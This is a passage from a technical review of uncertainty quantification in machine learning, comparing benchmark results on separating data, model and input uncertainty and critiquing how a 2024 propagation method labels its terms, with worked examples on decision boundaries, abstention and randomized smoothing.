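These identities hold whatever distributions are used. The distribution of the input error comes from a sensor specification, but the output noise and parameter uncertainty have to be estimated from the training data.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the estimates can be very inaccurate when data are scarce, even for simple models with exact calculations. For example, someone who considers every probability of heads equally likely has a total uncertainty of 1 bit about the next toss of a coin. The formula assigns 0.72 bits of this to data uncertainty and 0.28 bits to model uncertainty. But if the coin has two heads, there is no randomness, and enough tosses would remove the whole bit of uncertainty.

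Researchers also disagree about what the parts should measure. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that has narrowed the probability of an event to either 0 or 1. The two remaining models make opposite predictions, so model uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by mutual information. If it is instead defined by the number of models that are still plausible, it is almost minimal because only two are left.

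Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot be split exactly. Their evidence includes a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the inputs in the same order. The two estimates were also about equally good at recognising unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement between human labellers.

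Gruber and colleagues found that even in linear regression, the width of a prediction interval cannot be split into parts that add up to the whole. This problem does not apply to variances. Standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 combine to about 1.8 instead of 2.5, but their variances, 1 and 2.25, add up to the total variance of 3.25.

They also argue, more convincingly, that some correlation between the data and model parts is real, because a learner has to estimate both the parameters and the noise level from the same data. In linear regression, the variance of the estimated parameters is the noise variance multiplied by a factor that depends on the training inputs, so doubling the noise variance everywhere doubles both parts. We therefore cannot judge whether a correlation of 0.8 is too high without knowing the correct value.

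### A test with known answers

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, constructed regression problems in which the correct value is known. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and replaced the outcomes with artificial ones, which they created by drawing a random function from a known distribution and adding noise of known variance. Because they knew the distribution of functions, they could calculate which functions were still plausible given the training data. They combined the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two ways of covering the input space to make 312 tasks, and repeated each ten times.

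The correct data uncertainty is the variance of the noise they added. For model uncertainty, they used the expected squared error of the learner's prediction $\hat f(x)$ over the plausible functions $F$, leaving out the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F(x)-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(F(x)\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F(x)]-\hat f(x)\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the posterior variance, which measures how much the plausible functions differ. The second is the squared distance between the learner's prediction and the best prediction the data allow. The second term can be large if the learner's network is too simple or badly trained.

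Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and correct uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for data uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for model uncertainty. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. One of them, SNGP-Het, adds a Gaussian process to a neural network and limits how much each layer can stretch its input, so that the network's internal representations of unfamiliar inputs stay far from those of the training data.

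The correct data uncertainty and the posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so a perfect method would also have produced correlated estimates. The next table gives the correlation between each method's two estimates and how far it exceeded the correct correlation under two definitions of model uncertainty.

| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Excess, expected squared error | Excess, posterior variance |
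|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| VLGP (Gaussian process) | 0.51 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| NGBoost-NIG (boosted trees) | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |

The excess is small for ensembles and dropout when measured against posterior variance, which most of the methods try to estimate. These results are much less alarming than the correlations of 0.8 and above that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, although theirs came from classification rather than regression. A low correlation also does not guarantee accuracy, since the methods with the least excess were not the closest to the correct values.

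Rank correlations show only whether a method puts the inputs in the right order. A method that reported a tenth of the correct variance everywhere would still score 1. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether an engineer can trust a variance split such as 4, 2.25 and 1. It also used exact inputs, so it left out the third part, input uncertainty.

### Bias counted as data uncertainty

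In Wizgall and colleagues' test, the estimates of model uncertainty from every method followed the posterior variance more closely than the full expected squared error. They largely missed the error that comes from the learner's own bad fit. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, explain where this error goes. The variance head learns the average squared error. If the predicted mean is off by $b$, this is

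$$\sigma_y^2 + b^2 ,$$

and the network reports all of it as data uncertainty. In the example with $\theta$ and $x$, a bias of 1 would raise the estimated data part from 1 to 2. More training data or a better network could remove the additional 1, so it should count as model uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a curve that oscillates rapidly for small inputs and flattens for larger ones. The noise has a standard deviation of $x^2$, which is only 0.04 at $x=0.2$. An ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. In that region it overestimated the data uncertainty and estimated very little model uncertainty, because all its members had the same error.

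A variance head trained on noisy inputs includes the input noise in its predicted variance, so adding a propagated input variance can count that noise twice. In the contact-time example, a variance head trained on the sensor's readings already outputs the full 0.05 s². Adding the propagated 0.04 s² gives 0.09 s², almost twice the correct total. Errors-in-variables models, such as Martin and Elster's, are designed to separate input noise from output noise.

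The ensemble also misses part of the model uncertainty, because its members share one training set and differ only through random starting values and other chance events in training. A different training set from the same source would also have led to different networks. To measure both effects, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each. The variance over all 200 networks was larger than that within an ordinary ensemble of 10. The other methods they tried, including ensembles whose members each train on a resampled version of the data, also gave estimates that were too low. They recommend treating estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds.

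Wizgall and colleagues object to this standard because the variance over many training sets describes how the learning method behaves in general, while a user wants to know how much uncertainty remains given one particular training set. The two quantities can differ, so an ensemble that underestimates the first may not underestimate the second by the same amount.

### Do the parts help with decisions?

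An inaccurate split can still be useful for selecting training data. Depeweg and colleagues added data to a network's training set over 150 rounds, selecting inputs with either high model uncertainty or high total uncertainty. On a curve with uneven noise, selecting by model uncertainty gave a better average log-likelihood on test data, −1.79 against −1.92 for total uncertainty. In a simulated control problem, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third task, with outcomes in two separate groups, the two methods showed no clear difference because model and total uncertainty were high for the same inputs.

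Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, tested 19 combinations of methods that outline tumours, lung nodules and parts of the eye in medical images. Several doctors had annotated each image, so their disagreement served as a reference for data uncertainty. In most cases, the part that theory recommends for a task worked better than the alternative. For example, model uncertainty was better at detecting unfamiliar images, and data uncertainty at predicting where the doctors disagreed. Ensembles did best overall. In some networks, the model part almost disappeared. How well the methods other than ensembles detected unfamiliar images also depended on how they modelled data uncertainty, which suggests that the parts were still mixed.

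Success at such a task does not prove that an estimate is correct. Wizgall and colleagues trained their 17 methods on white wines and used the estimated model uncertainty to pick out red ones. Mostly the same methods did well as in the main test, but red wines differ so much from white ones that distance to the training data alone separates them almost perfectly. When Wizgall and colleagues compared only red and white wines at similar distances, ensembles came first, and the two best methods from the main test did little better than guessing.

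### Training the parts separately

In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) report a much cleaner separation. Most methods calculate both parts from the same predicted probabilities, but a prediction of 50% can mean either that the case is ambiguous or that the network has not learned enough. Mukherjee and colleagues instead gave a text classifier two heads that share no trainable parameters. One learns to predict how much human annotators disagree about a text, and the other learns to predict the size of the network's errors.

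On five datasets, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods, including ensembles and dropout. The main results used a penalty that directly discourages correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation on one dataset was 0.12 to 0.23 across 24 runs, so most of the reduction came from the separate heads.

The correct values in Wizgall and colleagues' regression tasks were correlated at 0.42, so a correlation near zero is not necessarily the right target. A penalty could make the estimates less correlated than the true quantities are. How well each head tracks what it is meant to measure is more informative. The data head's correlation with ambiguity was 0.42 to 0.74, against 0.21 to 0.41 for ensembles. This is a large improvement, but on at least three datasets the head had been trained on the same kind of annotator disagreement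 that was used to test it. The model head's correlation with actual errors was 0.33 to 0.38, only 0.07 or 0.08 higher than for ensembles.

The best evidence for the method comes from ambiguous questions. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well the model head distinguished wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From the least to the most ambiguous questions, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, while the score for ensembles fell from 0.73 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

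The method needs several annotations per example or another measure of ambiguity, which few datasets provide. For the robot, the equivalent would be repeated trials at the same true distance. The model head is also trained on errors on individual labels, and ambiguous cases produce such errors even if the network is as good as it can be, so some data uncertainty can still end up in the model part.

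## The 2024 method that estimates all three together, and its comparison with sampling

All the tests in the previous section treated the input as exact. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues also account for the sensor's precision. Their method combines any technique for estimating model uncertainty with either linearisation or input sampling, and gives a prediction with separate terms for input, data and model uncertainty. They presented it as a poster at the LatinX in AI workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

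### The calculation, line by line

The method needs a trained network, a reading $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma_x$ of its noise.

1. Choose a model-uncertainty technique that provides $M$ versions of the network, such as five ensemble members or 20 dropout passes.
2. Pass the input noise through these versions. With linearisation, each version $i$ gives its output at the reading, $f_i(\mu)$, and a propagated variance, $J_i\Sigma_xJ_i^\top$. With sampling, draw $N$ noisy copies of the reading, run all $M$ versions on each copy, and calculate the mean and variance of the $M$ outputs for that copy.
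3. Collect the results as a list of means $m_s$ and variances $v_s$.
4. Calculate the prediction and two of the uncertainties from the list:

$$\mu_o = \mathbb{E}[m_s], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{input}} = \mathrm{Var}[m_s], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}[v_s].$$

For regression, the data term is the output of the variance head, averaged over all the runs.

For classification, the quantities in step 4 are logits, with one value per class. The method turns them into three sets of probabilities:

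$$p_{\text{data}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mu_o), \quad p_{\text{input}} = \mathrm{ssm}(\mu_o, \sigma^2_{\text{input}}), \quad p_{\text{model}} = \mathrm{ssm}(\mu_o, \sigma^2_{\text{model}}).$$

Here ssm is the sampling softmax, the average softmax over random Gaussian logits. So even the linearised version uses some random sampling in classification, but only of the logits, which takes little computation. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared the results from different numbers of draws with a reference result from 100,000. They needed at least 100 draws to avoid choosing the wrong class through sampling error.

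In the classification formulas, all three sets of probabilities contain $\mu_o$, so the "input" probabilities can look uncertain even with a perfect sensor. For the robot's logits of 1.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 0.84 bits with no logit noise, and a standard deviation of 1.8 in each logit raises it only to 0.95 bits. At the decision boundary, the entropy is 1 bit regardless of the noise.

The sampling softmax also draws each logit independently, which discards the covariances between them. Suppose noise always moves two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. The variance of their difference is then four times the variance of one logit, but independent draws give only twice the variance of one logit.

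The method averages the logits of the versions, whereas an ensemble usually averages their probabilities. The two averages can predict different classes. For example, if three versions give logit differences of 4, −1 and −1.5 between two classes, the average is 0.5, which gives the first class a probability of 0.62. Averaging the three probabilities instead gives the first class 0.48, which makes the second class more likely.

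Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues describe the total uncertainty as the sum of the three terms. This holds for variances in regression, but in classification the probabilities and entropies of the separate terms do not add up to the total, as Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had pointed out.

The 2024 paper calls both linearisation and sampling approximate, on the grounds that no exact formula exists. That claim is too broad, because Thompson and McCrory derive exact means and covariances for networks with one hidden ReLU layer.

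### The cost claim

According to Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, computing time grows in proportion to $M$ for linearisation, written $O(M)$, and to $N \times M$ for sampling, written $O(NM)$. They conclude that linearisation adds very little computation to the model-uncertainty technique.

The formula $O(M)$ is correct for a given network, but it doesn't show how much computation the derivatives take. For a five-member ensemble that classifies 784-pixel images into ten classes, linearisation takes 5 forward and 50 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this is equivalent to 105 forward passes. Sampling with 100 noisy copies of the image takes 500. Linearisation is about five times faster in this case, rather than the hundred times suggested by counting only forward passes. With 100 outputs and at least as many inputs, it would be slower than sampling.

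### The experiments

The main experiment used Two Moons, an artificial dataset with two classes of points arranged in interleaving half-circles. In the standard version, each half-circle has a radius of 1, and the two are 0.5 apart at their closest. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on points with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, then tested them with assumed input noise of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The highest noise level is twice the narrowest gap between the classes, so a point's measured position is often a poor guide to its class.

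The paper compared an ordinary network with four techniques for model uncertainty: dropout, DropConnect, Flipout and a five-member ensemble. The first three used 20 passes each. All of them acted only on the last two layers.

A second experiment, on regression, used the curve

$$y = x\sin x + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2x ,$$

where both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.3. The total output noise therefore grows from 0.3 at $x=0$ to 3.0 at $x=10$. The training set had 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 10, without input noise, and another 200 inputs between 10 and 12 tested the networks outside the training range.

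Before giving their results, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues stated what a good method should do as input noise increases. The table compares those expectations with the results they reported.

| Term | Expected | Sampling | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Rises | Rises | Changes very little |
| Data | Roughly constant | Becomes noisier in classification | Roughly constant |
| Model | Rises less than the input term | Rises a little in classification, unaffected in regression | Rises clearly |

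The decision boundary also became noisy and lost its shape with sampling, but stayed clear with linearisation. The pattern was similar for all the model-uncertainty techniques.

These results come from looking at plots. The paper contains no numerical scores and does not give the number of noisy copies, $N$. Too few copies would make the boundary ragged through random error alone.

Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues call the flat input term the main drawback of linearisation, and by their own criteria sampling did better on that term. They still conclude that linearisation gives better uncertainty estimates and separates the sources more consistently. But with linearisation, the averaged logits are those at the reading itself, so neither the boundary nor the data term can change with the assumed noise. Their stability follows from the formula and is not evidence of a better estimate. With sampling,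 any random error in the averaged logits enters all three sets of probabilities, which may explain why all three became noisier.

### Why the input and model labels may be exchanged

The flat input term is also strange because the propagated variance $J\Sigma_xJ^\top$ is proportional to the input variance, so raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.0 must multiply the propagated variance by 16. Linearisation can give the wrong size for the spread, but it cannot make the spread independent of the noise, except where the slope is zero.

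A likely explanation is that step 4 applies the same two formulas to lists with different contents.

| | Sampling | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|
| One list entry for each | Noisy copy of the input | Version of the network |
| Mean in each entry | Average output of all versions | One version's output at the reading |
| Variance in each entry | Disagreement between versions | Propagated input noise |
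| Variance of the means, labelled "input" | Spread caused by the input | Disagreement between versions |
| Average of the variances, labelled "model" | Average disagreement between versions | Average propagated input noise |

With sampling, the method conditions on the input in the law of total variance, and the "input" and "model" labels are both correct. With linearisation, the labels are swapped. The term labelled "input" measures disagreement between versions of the network, which is model uncertainty, and the term labelled "model" measures the input noise.

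The next table shows the effect for the earlier example of $f = \theta x$, with a reading of 3 and a slope $\theta$ of mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The variances come from the published formulas and assume enough samples and network versions to make random error negligible.

| Input noise | Linearisation, "input" | Linearisation, "model" | Sampling, "input" | Sampling, "model" | Total for either |
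|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 2.27 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 2.31 | 3.31 |
| 1.0 | 2.25 | 4.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 6.50 |

Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues reported this pattern. With linearisation, the "input" term stays flat and the "model" term rises, whereas with sampling the input term rises and the model term increases only slightly. Both methods give the same total and differ only in how they divide it between the two terms.

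The labels are most clearly wrong in the first row, where the sensor is perfect but linearisation attributes all the variance to the input and none to the model. At a noise of 0.25, 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the slope, but an engineer relying on the linearised labels could waste money on a better sensor instead of collecting more training data.

If the labels were exchanged, the drawback that Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues identified in linearisation would disappear. Linearisation's input term would rise with the noise while its data and model terms stayed constant, which is close to what they expected of a good method.

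This explanation is inferred from the published formulas, and the program behind the plots may have worked differently. It does not exactly fit the regression experiment, where the "input" term rose slightly with linearisation, although the formulas make it constant for a fixed reading. Random variation between dropout passes could cause small changes, since a variance estimated from 20 passes has a relative error of about 32%. The noise used to corrupt the inputs in the regression test, described in the paper's appendix, is another possible cause. If it moved the readings themselves, the network versions would have been compared at different points for each noise level.

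In classification, the softmax could also make a rising variance look flat, because the entropy near the boundary is already close to its maximum. But this would affect sampling too, and the regression results show the same pattern without a softmax.

A rerun that printed the variances could show whether the "input" and "model" labels are exchanged. The ordinary network has only one version, so its model term should be zero. If the labels are exchanged, linearisation will instead give it an "input" term of zero and a "model" term that grows with the noise. The regression curve provides a second check. Propagated noise should almost vanish at the curve's turning points, near $x = 2.0$, 4.9 and 8.0, because the curve is flat there, whereas the spread of the ensemble's predictions has no particular reason to vanish.

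### How accurate the terms would be with the right labels

Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues had no ground truth for their uncertainties, but for the input term in the regression experiment we can calculate one, because the true curve is known. If the true input is Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $x\sin x$ is

$$e^{-\sigma^2/2}\,(m\sin m + \sigma^2\cos m),$$

and a similar formula gives the mean square, and from it the variance. The table shows the resulting standard deviations at a steep part of the curve and close to a peak.

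| Reading | Input noise | Correct st. dev. | Linearised st. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 3.94 | 5.48 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.69 | 0.17 |

At a reading of 6, linearisation estimates the uncertainty accurately for the lowest noise level but about 40% too high for the highest. At 8, it misses nearly all of the uncertainty, and at a noise of 1.0 it predicts 7.9 when the correct mean is 4.7. These figures assume a network that has learned the curve perfectly, for which sampling would converge on the correct values.

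With real networks, sampling is less reliable near the edge of the training data. For a reading of 9.5 and noise of 1.0, about 31% of the noisy copies lie beyond 10, where the network had no training examples. On almost the same curve, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori found estimates of data uncertainty unreliable in that region. Ensembles and Flipout, for example, predicted a constant noise level although the true noise keeps growing. Linearisation avoids running the network there because it assumes the curve continues as a straight line.

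Even if the labels were correct, separating data from model uncertainty in classification would still be a problem. *A Deeper Look* addressed it by passing Gaussian logits through the sampling softmax, and the 2024 method adapts that approach. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the Gaussian-logit and entropy-based approaches and concluded that neither separates the two sources. It proposed the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, a measure of whether each estimate corresponds to the kind of uncertainty it is meant to capture.

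### Does input noise become model uncertainty?

Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues interpret the rise in the "model" term as a finding about uncertainty itself. They argue that input noise becomes model uncertainty in the network because the output spread depends on the model's equations. They list this interpretation among the paper's main contributions, but in the regression appendix they call the result unexpected.

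If the labels are exchanged, the plots do not support this interpretation, leaving only the argument for it. That argument conflicts with the usual definition of model uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more training data can reduce. For example, the robot's contact time in seconds is exactly twice the distance in metres, so no parameter is uncertain, yet a sensor error of 0.1 m still produces an error of 0.2 s. The size of this error depends on the equation, but only a better sensor would reduce it.

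The same is true when the network has to learn the equation. In the example with $\theta$ and $x$, linearisation gives a "model" term of 4.25 at an input noise of 1.0. With unlimited training data, the slope would be known to be exactly 2, but the term would fall only to 4, about 94% of its original value.

The missing 6% is the interaction between the two errors, and in this limited sense input noise adds to model uncertainty. The network's slope also determines how much noise reaches the output, so the input term can be wrong if the network is poorly trained. A slope of 1.5 gives a propagated variance of 2.25, and a slope of 2.5 gives 6.25. More training data would narrow this range but would not remove the sensor's contribution.

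Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues' second explanation is that information about the input noise lets the network learn a better boundary but makes the learning problem harder. This cannot explain the trend, because they trained with a fixed noise of 0.1 and varied the noise level only in testing, when the parameters no longer changed.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning-Based Prediction* (2025) treats input uncertainty as aleatoric and represents model uncertainty by an additional standard Gaussian random variable. The prediction depends on the uncertain inputs and this variable, so the method can propagate the two uncertainties together and still distinguish them.

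### Code and later statements

The paper has no link to its code, and the conference page of Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues shows neither code nor a correction.

The first author's other work supports exchanging the labels. In 2022, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori defined model uncertainty as the variance of the means from different network versions. With linearisation, the 2024 method calculates exactly this variance but labels it "input". Valdenegro-Toro's 2026 lecture notes repeat the 2022 definition, describe disagreement between models as "by definition epistemic uncertainty", and classify sensor noise as data uncertainty.

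The notes still include part of the 2024 view, that inputs have no model uncertainty by themselves and "obtain" it only by passing through a model. This is consistent with a network adding its own uncertainty to that of the input, but it does not mean that training can reduce the sensor's noise.

*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025), a follow-up by two of the 2024 paper's three authors, does not cite that paper and leaves separating the uncertainties to future work.

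## Where the decision boundary should lie when inputs are noisy

A sensor error changes a classifier's answer only if a decision boundary lies between the reading and the true input. The robot's network switches from "brake" to "carry on" at 2.05 m. An error of 0.1 m makes no difference at a reading of 1.5 m, but at 2.0 m it can cause the wrong command. Nearly all the harm from input noise therefore occurs at readings within two or three standard deviations of a boundary.

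### The chance that noise flips the class

Let the margin $m(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of its closest rival. Linearisation treats the margin at the true input as Gaussian, with mean $m(\mu)$ and standard deviation $s$. The class flips if the margin falls below zero, so

$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(\mu)}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\nabla m^\top\,\Sigma_x\,\nabla m}\,.$$

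Suppose the margin is 1, its gradient $\nabla m$ has length 2, and every input has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $s = 2\sigma$, and the chance of a flip is 2.3% when $\sigma$ is 0.25, 16% when it is 0.5 and 31% when it is 1. The 31% matches the robot's chance of a flip at 2.0 m because both inputs are half a standard deviation from the boundary.

With several rival classes, one can apply the formula to each. The chance that at least one of them overtakes the predicted class lies between the largest result and the sum of the results.

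This is the chance that the network would have chosen another class at the true input. The chance that the prediction is wrong also depends on data and model uncertainty. An ensemble can account for some of the model uncertainty. If five networks put the robot's boundary at 1.95, 2.00, 2.05, 2.10 and 2.15 m, the average probability of "carry on" at a reading of 2.00 m is 35% instead of 31%.

However large the noise, linearisation can give the other class a probability close to 50% but never above it, because a tangent has only one decision boundary and the reading lies on the predicted class's side of it.

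### Handing over doubtful cases

A system can use the flip probability to decide when to abstain and leave the decision to a person or a slower backup. If a wrong decision has loss $C$ and a handover has loss $c$, handing over has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a wrong decision exceeds $c/C$. If the loss from an error is 20 times the loss from a handover, and input noise is the only source of error, the threshold is a flip probability of 5%.

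A threshold of 5% corresponds to 1.64 standard deviations. In clear weather, with a sensor error of 0.1 m, the robot would hand over at readings between 1.89 and 2.21 m. In fog, with an error of 0.3 m, it would hand over between 1.56 and 2.54 m. The boundary is at 2.05 m in both cases, but the band around it is three times as wide in fog because the sensor is less precise.

One mistake may also be worse than the other. If a collision is nine times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should brake whenever the chance that the pallet is within 2.05 m exceeds 10%. It should then switch to "carry on" at 2.18 m in clear weather and at 2.43 m in fog. The best switching point depends on the sensor's precision even for a linear network, although linearisation and sampling both leave that network's own boundary at 2.05 m.

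### Shift and jitter

Linearisation always gives $f(\mu)$ as the mean prediction, so it cannot move any network's decision boundary. With sampling, the boundary in the Two Moons plots of Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues became noisy and, for a different reason, lost its shape.

Monte Carlo sampling smooths the decision boundary because it averages the network's output over a neighbourhood of the reading. A wider neighbourhood removes more detail, and even unlimited samples would not prevent this. The effect depends on the boundary's curvature and is zero for a flat boundary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that averaging a two-class linear classifier over Gaussian noise leaves every prediction unchanged. For a circular boundary of radius $R$ in two dimensions, the second-order correction to the mean gives an inward shift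 of about $\sigma^2/2R$ when the noise $\sigma$ is small compared with $R$. With $R = 1$, the shift is about 0.03 for $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.13 for $\sigma = 0.5$.

The raggedness, or jitter, comes from using a finite number of copies $N$. Near a flat boundary, random error in the average logit difference displaces the boundary by about $\sigma/\sqrt N$, independently at every point of the plot. When $\sigma$ is 1.0, the displacement is 0.22 with 20 copies, 0.10 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. The two moons are only 0.5 apart at their closest, so 20 copies would make the boundary visibly ragged.

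Increasing $N$ separates the effects, because it removes the jitter and leaves the shift. A test that needs less computation is to add the same set of random errors to every point in the plot. The boundary may then be slightly displaced as a whole, but it will not be ragged.

### An interval that is narrow compared with the noise

The shift can be right, as a simple example shows. A classifier with the score $1-|x|$ labels an input $x$ "inside" when $|x|$ is less than 1 and "outside" otherwise. A ReLU network with two hidden units can compute this score exactly. Suppose the classifier always classifies the true input correctly, the measured input is 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.

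The score at the reading is 0.5 and its slope is −1. Linearisation therefore gives "inside" a probability of $\Phi(0.5/2) = 0.60$. The exact probability is that of a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2 falling between −1 and 1:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-0.5}{2}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-0.5}{2}\right) = 0.60 - 0.23 = 0.37 .$$

Linearisation misses the 0.23 probability that the input lies below −1, because the tangent at 0.5 accounts for only the boundary at 1. The better decision is "outside", which is wrong 37% of the time, compared with 63% for "inside".

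| Noise | "Inside" at 0.5, linearised | "Inside" at 0.5, exact | Linearised boundary | Best boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | ±1 | ±1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | ±1 | ±0.93 |
| 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.54 | ±1 | ±0.74 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.37 | ±1 | none |

For a reading of 0.5, the best answer changes to "outside" at a noise level of about 1.39. Above 1.48, "outside" is the better answer for every reading. The 1.48 limit agrees with a formula in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) for the noise level at which averaging makes an interval disappear.

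Linearisation leaves the boundary where it was, but other propagation methods can move it. Moment matching computes the exact mean of $1-|x|$, which is −0.65 here, so it also predicts "outside". It treats the score as Gaussian and gives "inside" a probability of 0.30, close to the exact 0.37. Shekhovtsov and colleagues found a similar improvement in LeNet. At their highest noise level, the KL divergence from the sampled class probabilities was 5.09 for an ordinary forward pass and 0.07 for moment matching. In their deeper network, it fell only from 4.42 to 1.71.

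The boundary also depends on what the sampling method averages. Counting how many noisy copies fall inside gives the best boundary in the table. The 2024 method of Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues averages logits instead, which gives extra weight to copies that land far outside and can move the boundary too far in. At a noise of 1, the boundary lies at ±0.73 instead of ±0.93, and the "inside" region disappears at a noise of 1.25 instead of 1.48.

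The same errors affect abstention. At a reading of 0.01 with a noise of 0.6, linearisation gives a flip probability of 4.9%, just under a 5% threshold for abstaining, but the exact probability is 9.6% because the noise can cross either boundary.

With many inputs, the error can be far larger. For a class that occupies a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that averaging makes the region vanish at a noise standard deviation of about 0.14. At that level, roughly half of the noisy copies of a reading just beside the centre land outside the ball. Linearisation puts the flip probability at about one in a trillion, because the nearest boundary is seven standard deviations away.

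### When the boundary should stay where it is

The calculation for $|x|$ assumes that we know the size of the noise but nothing else about the true input. The true input is spread symmetrically around the reading only under these assumptions.

Suppose instead that true inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reading of 0.5 from a sensor whose noise has standard deviation 2 is then weak evidence compared with this prior. Combining the two gives a Gaussian for the true input with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.89, so the probability of "inside" is 0.73. The fixed boundary and sampling from the combined distribution both give the right answer here, but sampling around the raw reading gives the wrong one.

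Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, describe this as a basic obstacle to prediction. Even if we knew exactly how the outcome depends on the true input and how the sensor errs, we could not predict the outcome from a reading without knowing the distribution of true inputs. They construct prediction intervals that reach the intended coverage in large samples even if the assumed distribution is wrong, although assuming the correct distribution makes the intervals less variable.

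The boundary should also not move if the training inputs carried the same noise as the new reading. Its position already reflects that noise, so averaging the network's probabilities over the noise would count it twice, just as adding a propagated variance to a variance head's output can. In the $|x|$ example with a noise of 1 and true inputs spread evenly over a wide range, a network trained on noisy readings learns the best boundary, ±0.93. Averaging its probabilities over the same noise again is equivalent to a total noise of 1.41 and moves the boundary to ±0.44.

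Statisticians have long debated the similar question of whether to correct a model for input noise when future predictions will also use noisy inputs. *MEBoost* (2017) cites an argument by Buonaccorsi against doing so. In simple linear regression with plenty of data, the uncorrected model predicts at least as well. In the paper's simulations, however, correction reduced prediction error even for noisy inputs. Jiang and Ma likewise found that using the known relation between outcome and true input improved predictions substantially over fitting the outcome directly to noisy readings. So the argument against correction does not always hold, which is also the view in *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019).

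The case for correction is clearer when the noise differs between training and use. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* gives the example of noisy training inputs followed by exact inputs in use. The Two Moons experiment instead has much more noise in testing than in training. Counting the training noise of 0.1 twice would matter little, because it would raise the test noise only from 0.25 to 0.27.

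The best boundary in that experiment changes with the noise, even if we take into account that the true points lie on two half-circles. As the noise grows, a reading carries less information about where on a half-circle the point came from, and the best boundary straightens towards a line halfway between the average positions of the two half-circles. The boundary should therefore lose its shape under heavy noise, although sampling around the raw reading will not put it in exactly the right place. The jitter is the only clear fault of sampling, and more copies would remove it.

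### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Sensor error isn't chosen to change the prediction, whereas an adversary picks the change that does the most damage. For a flat boundary, if random noise flips the class with probability $p$, the flip formula gives the distance to the boundary as $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the smallest change an adversary needs.

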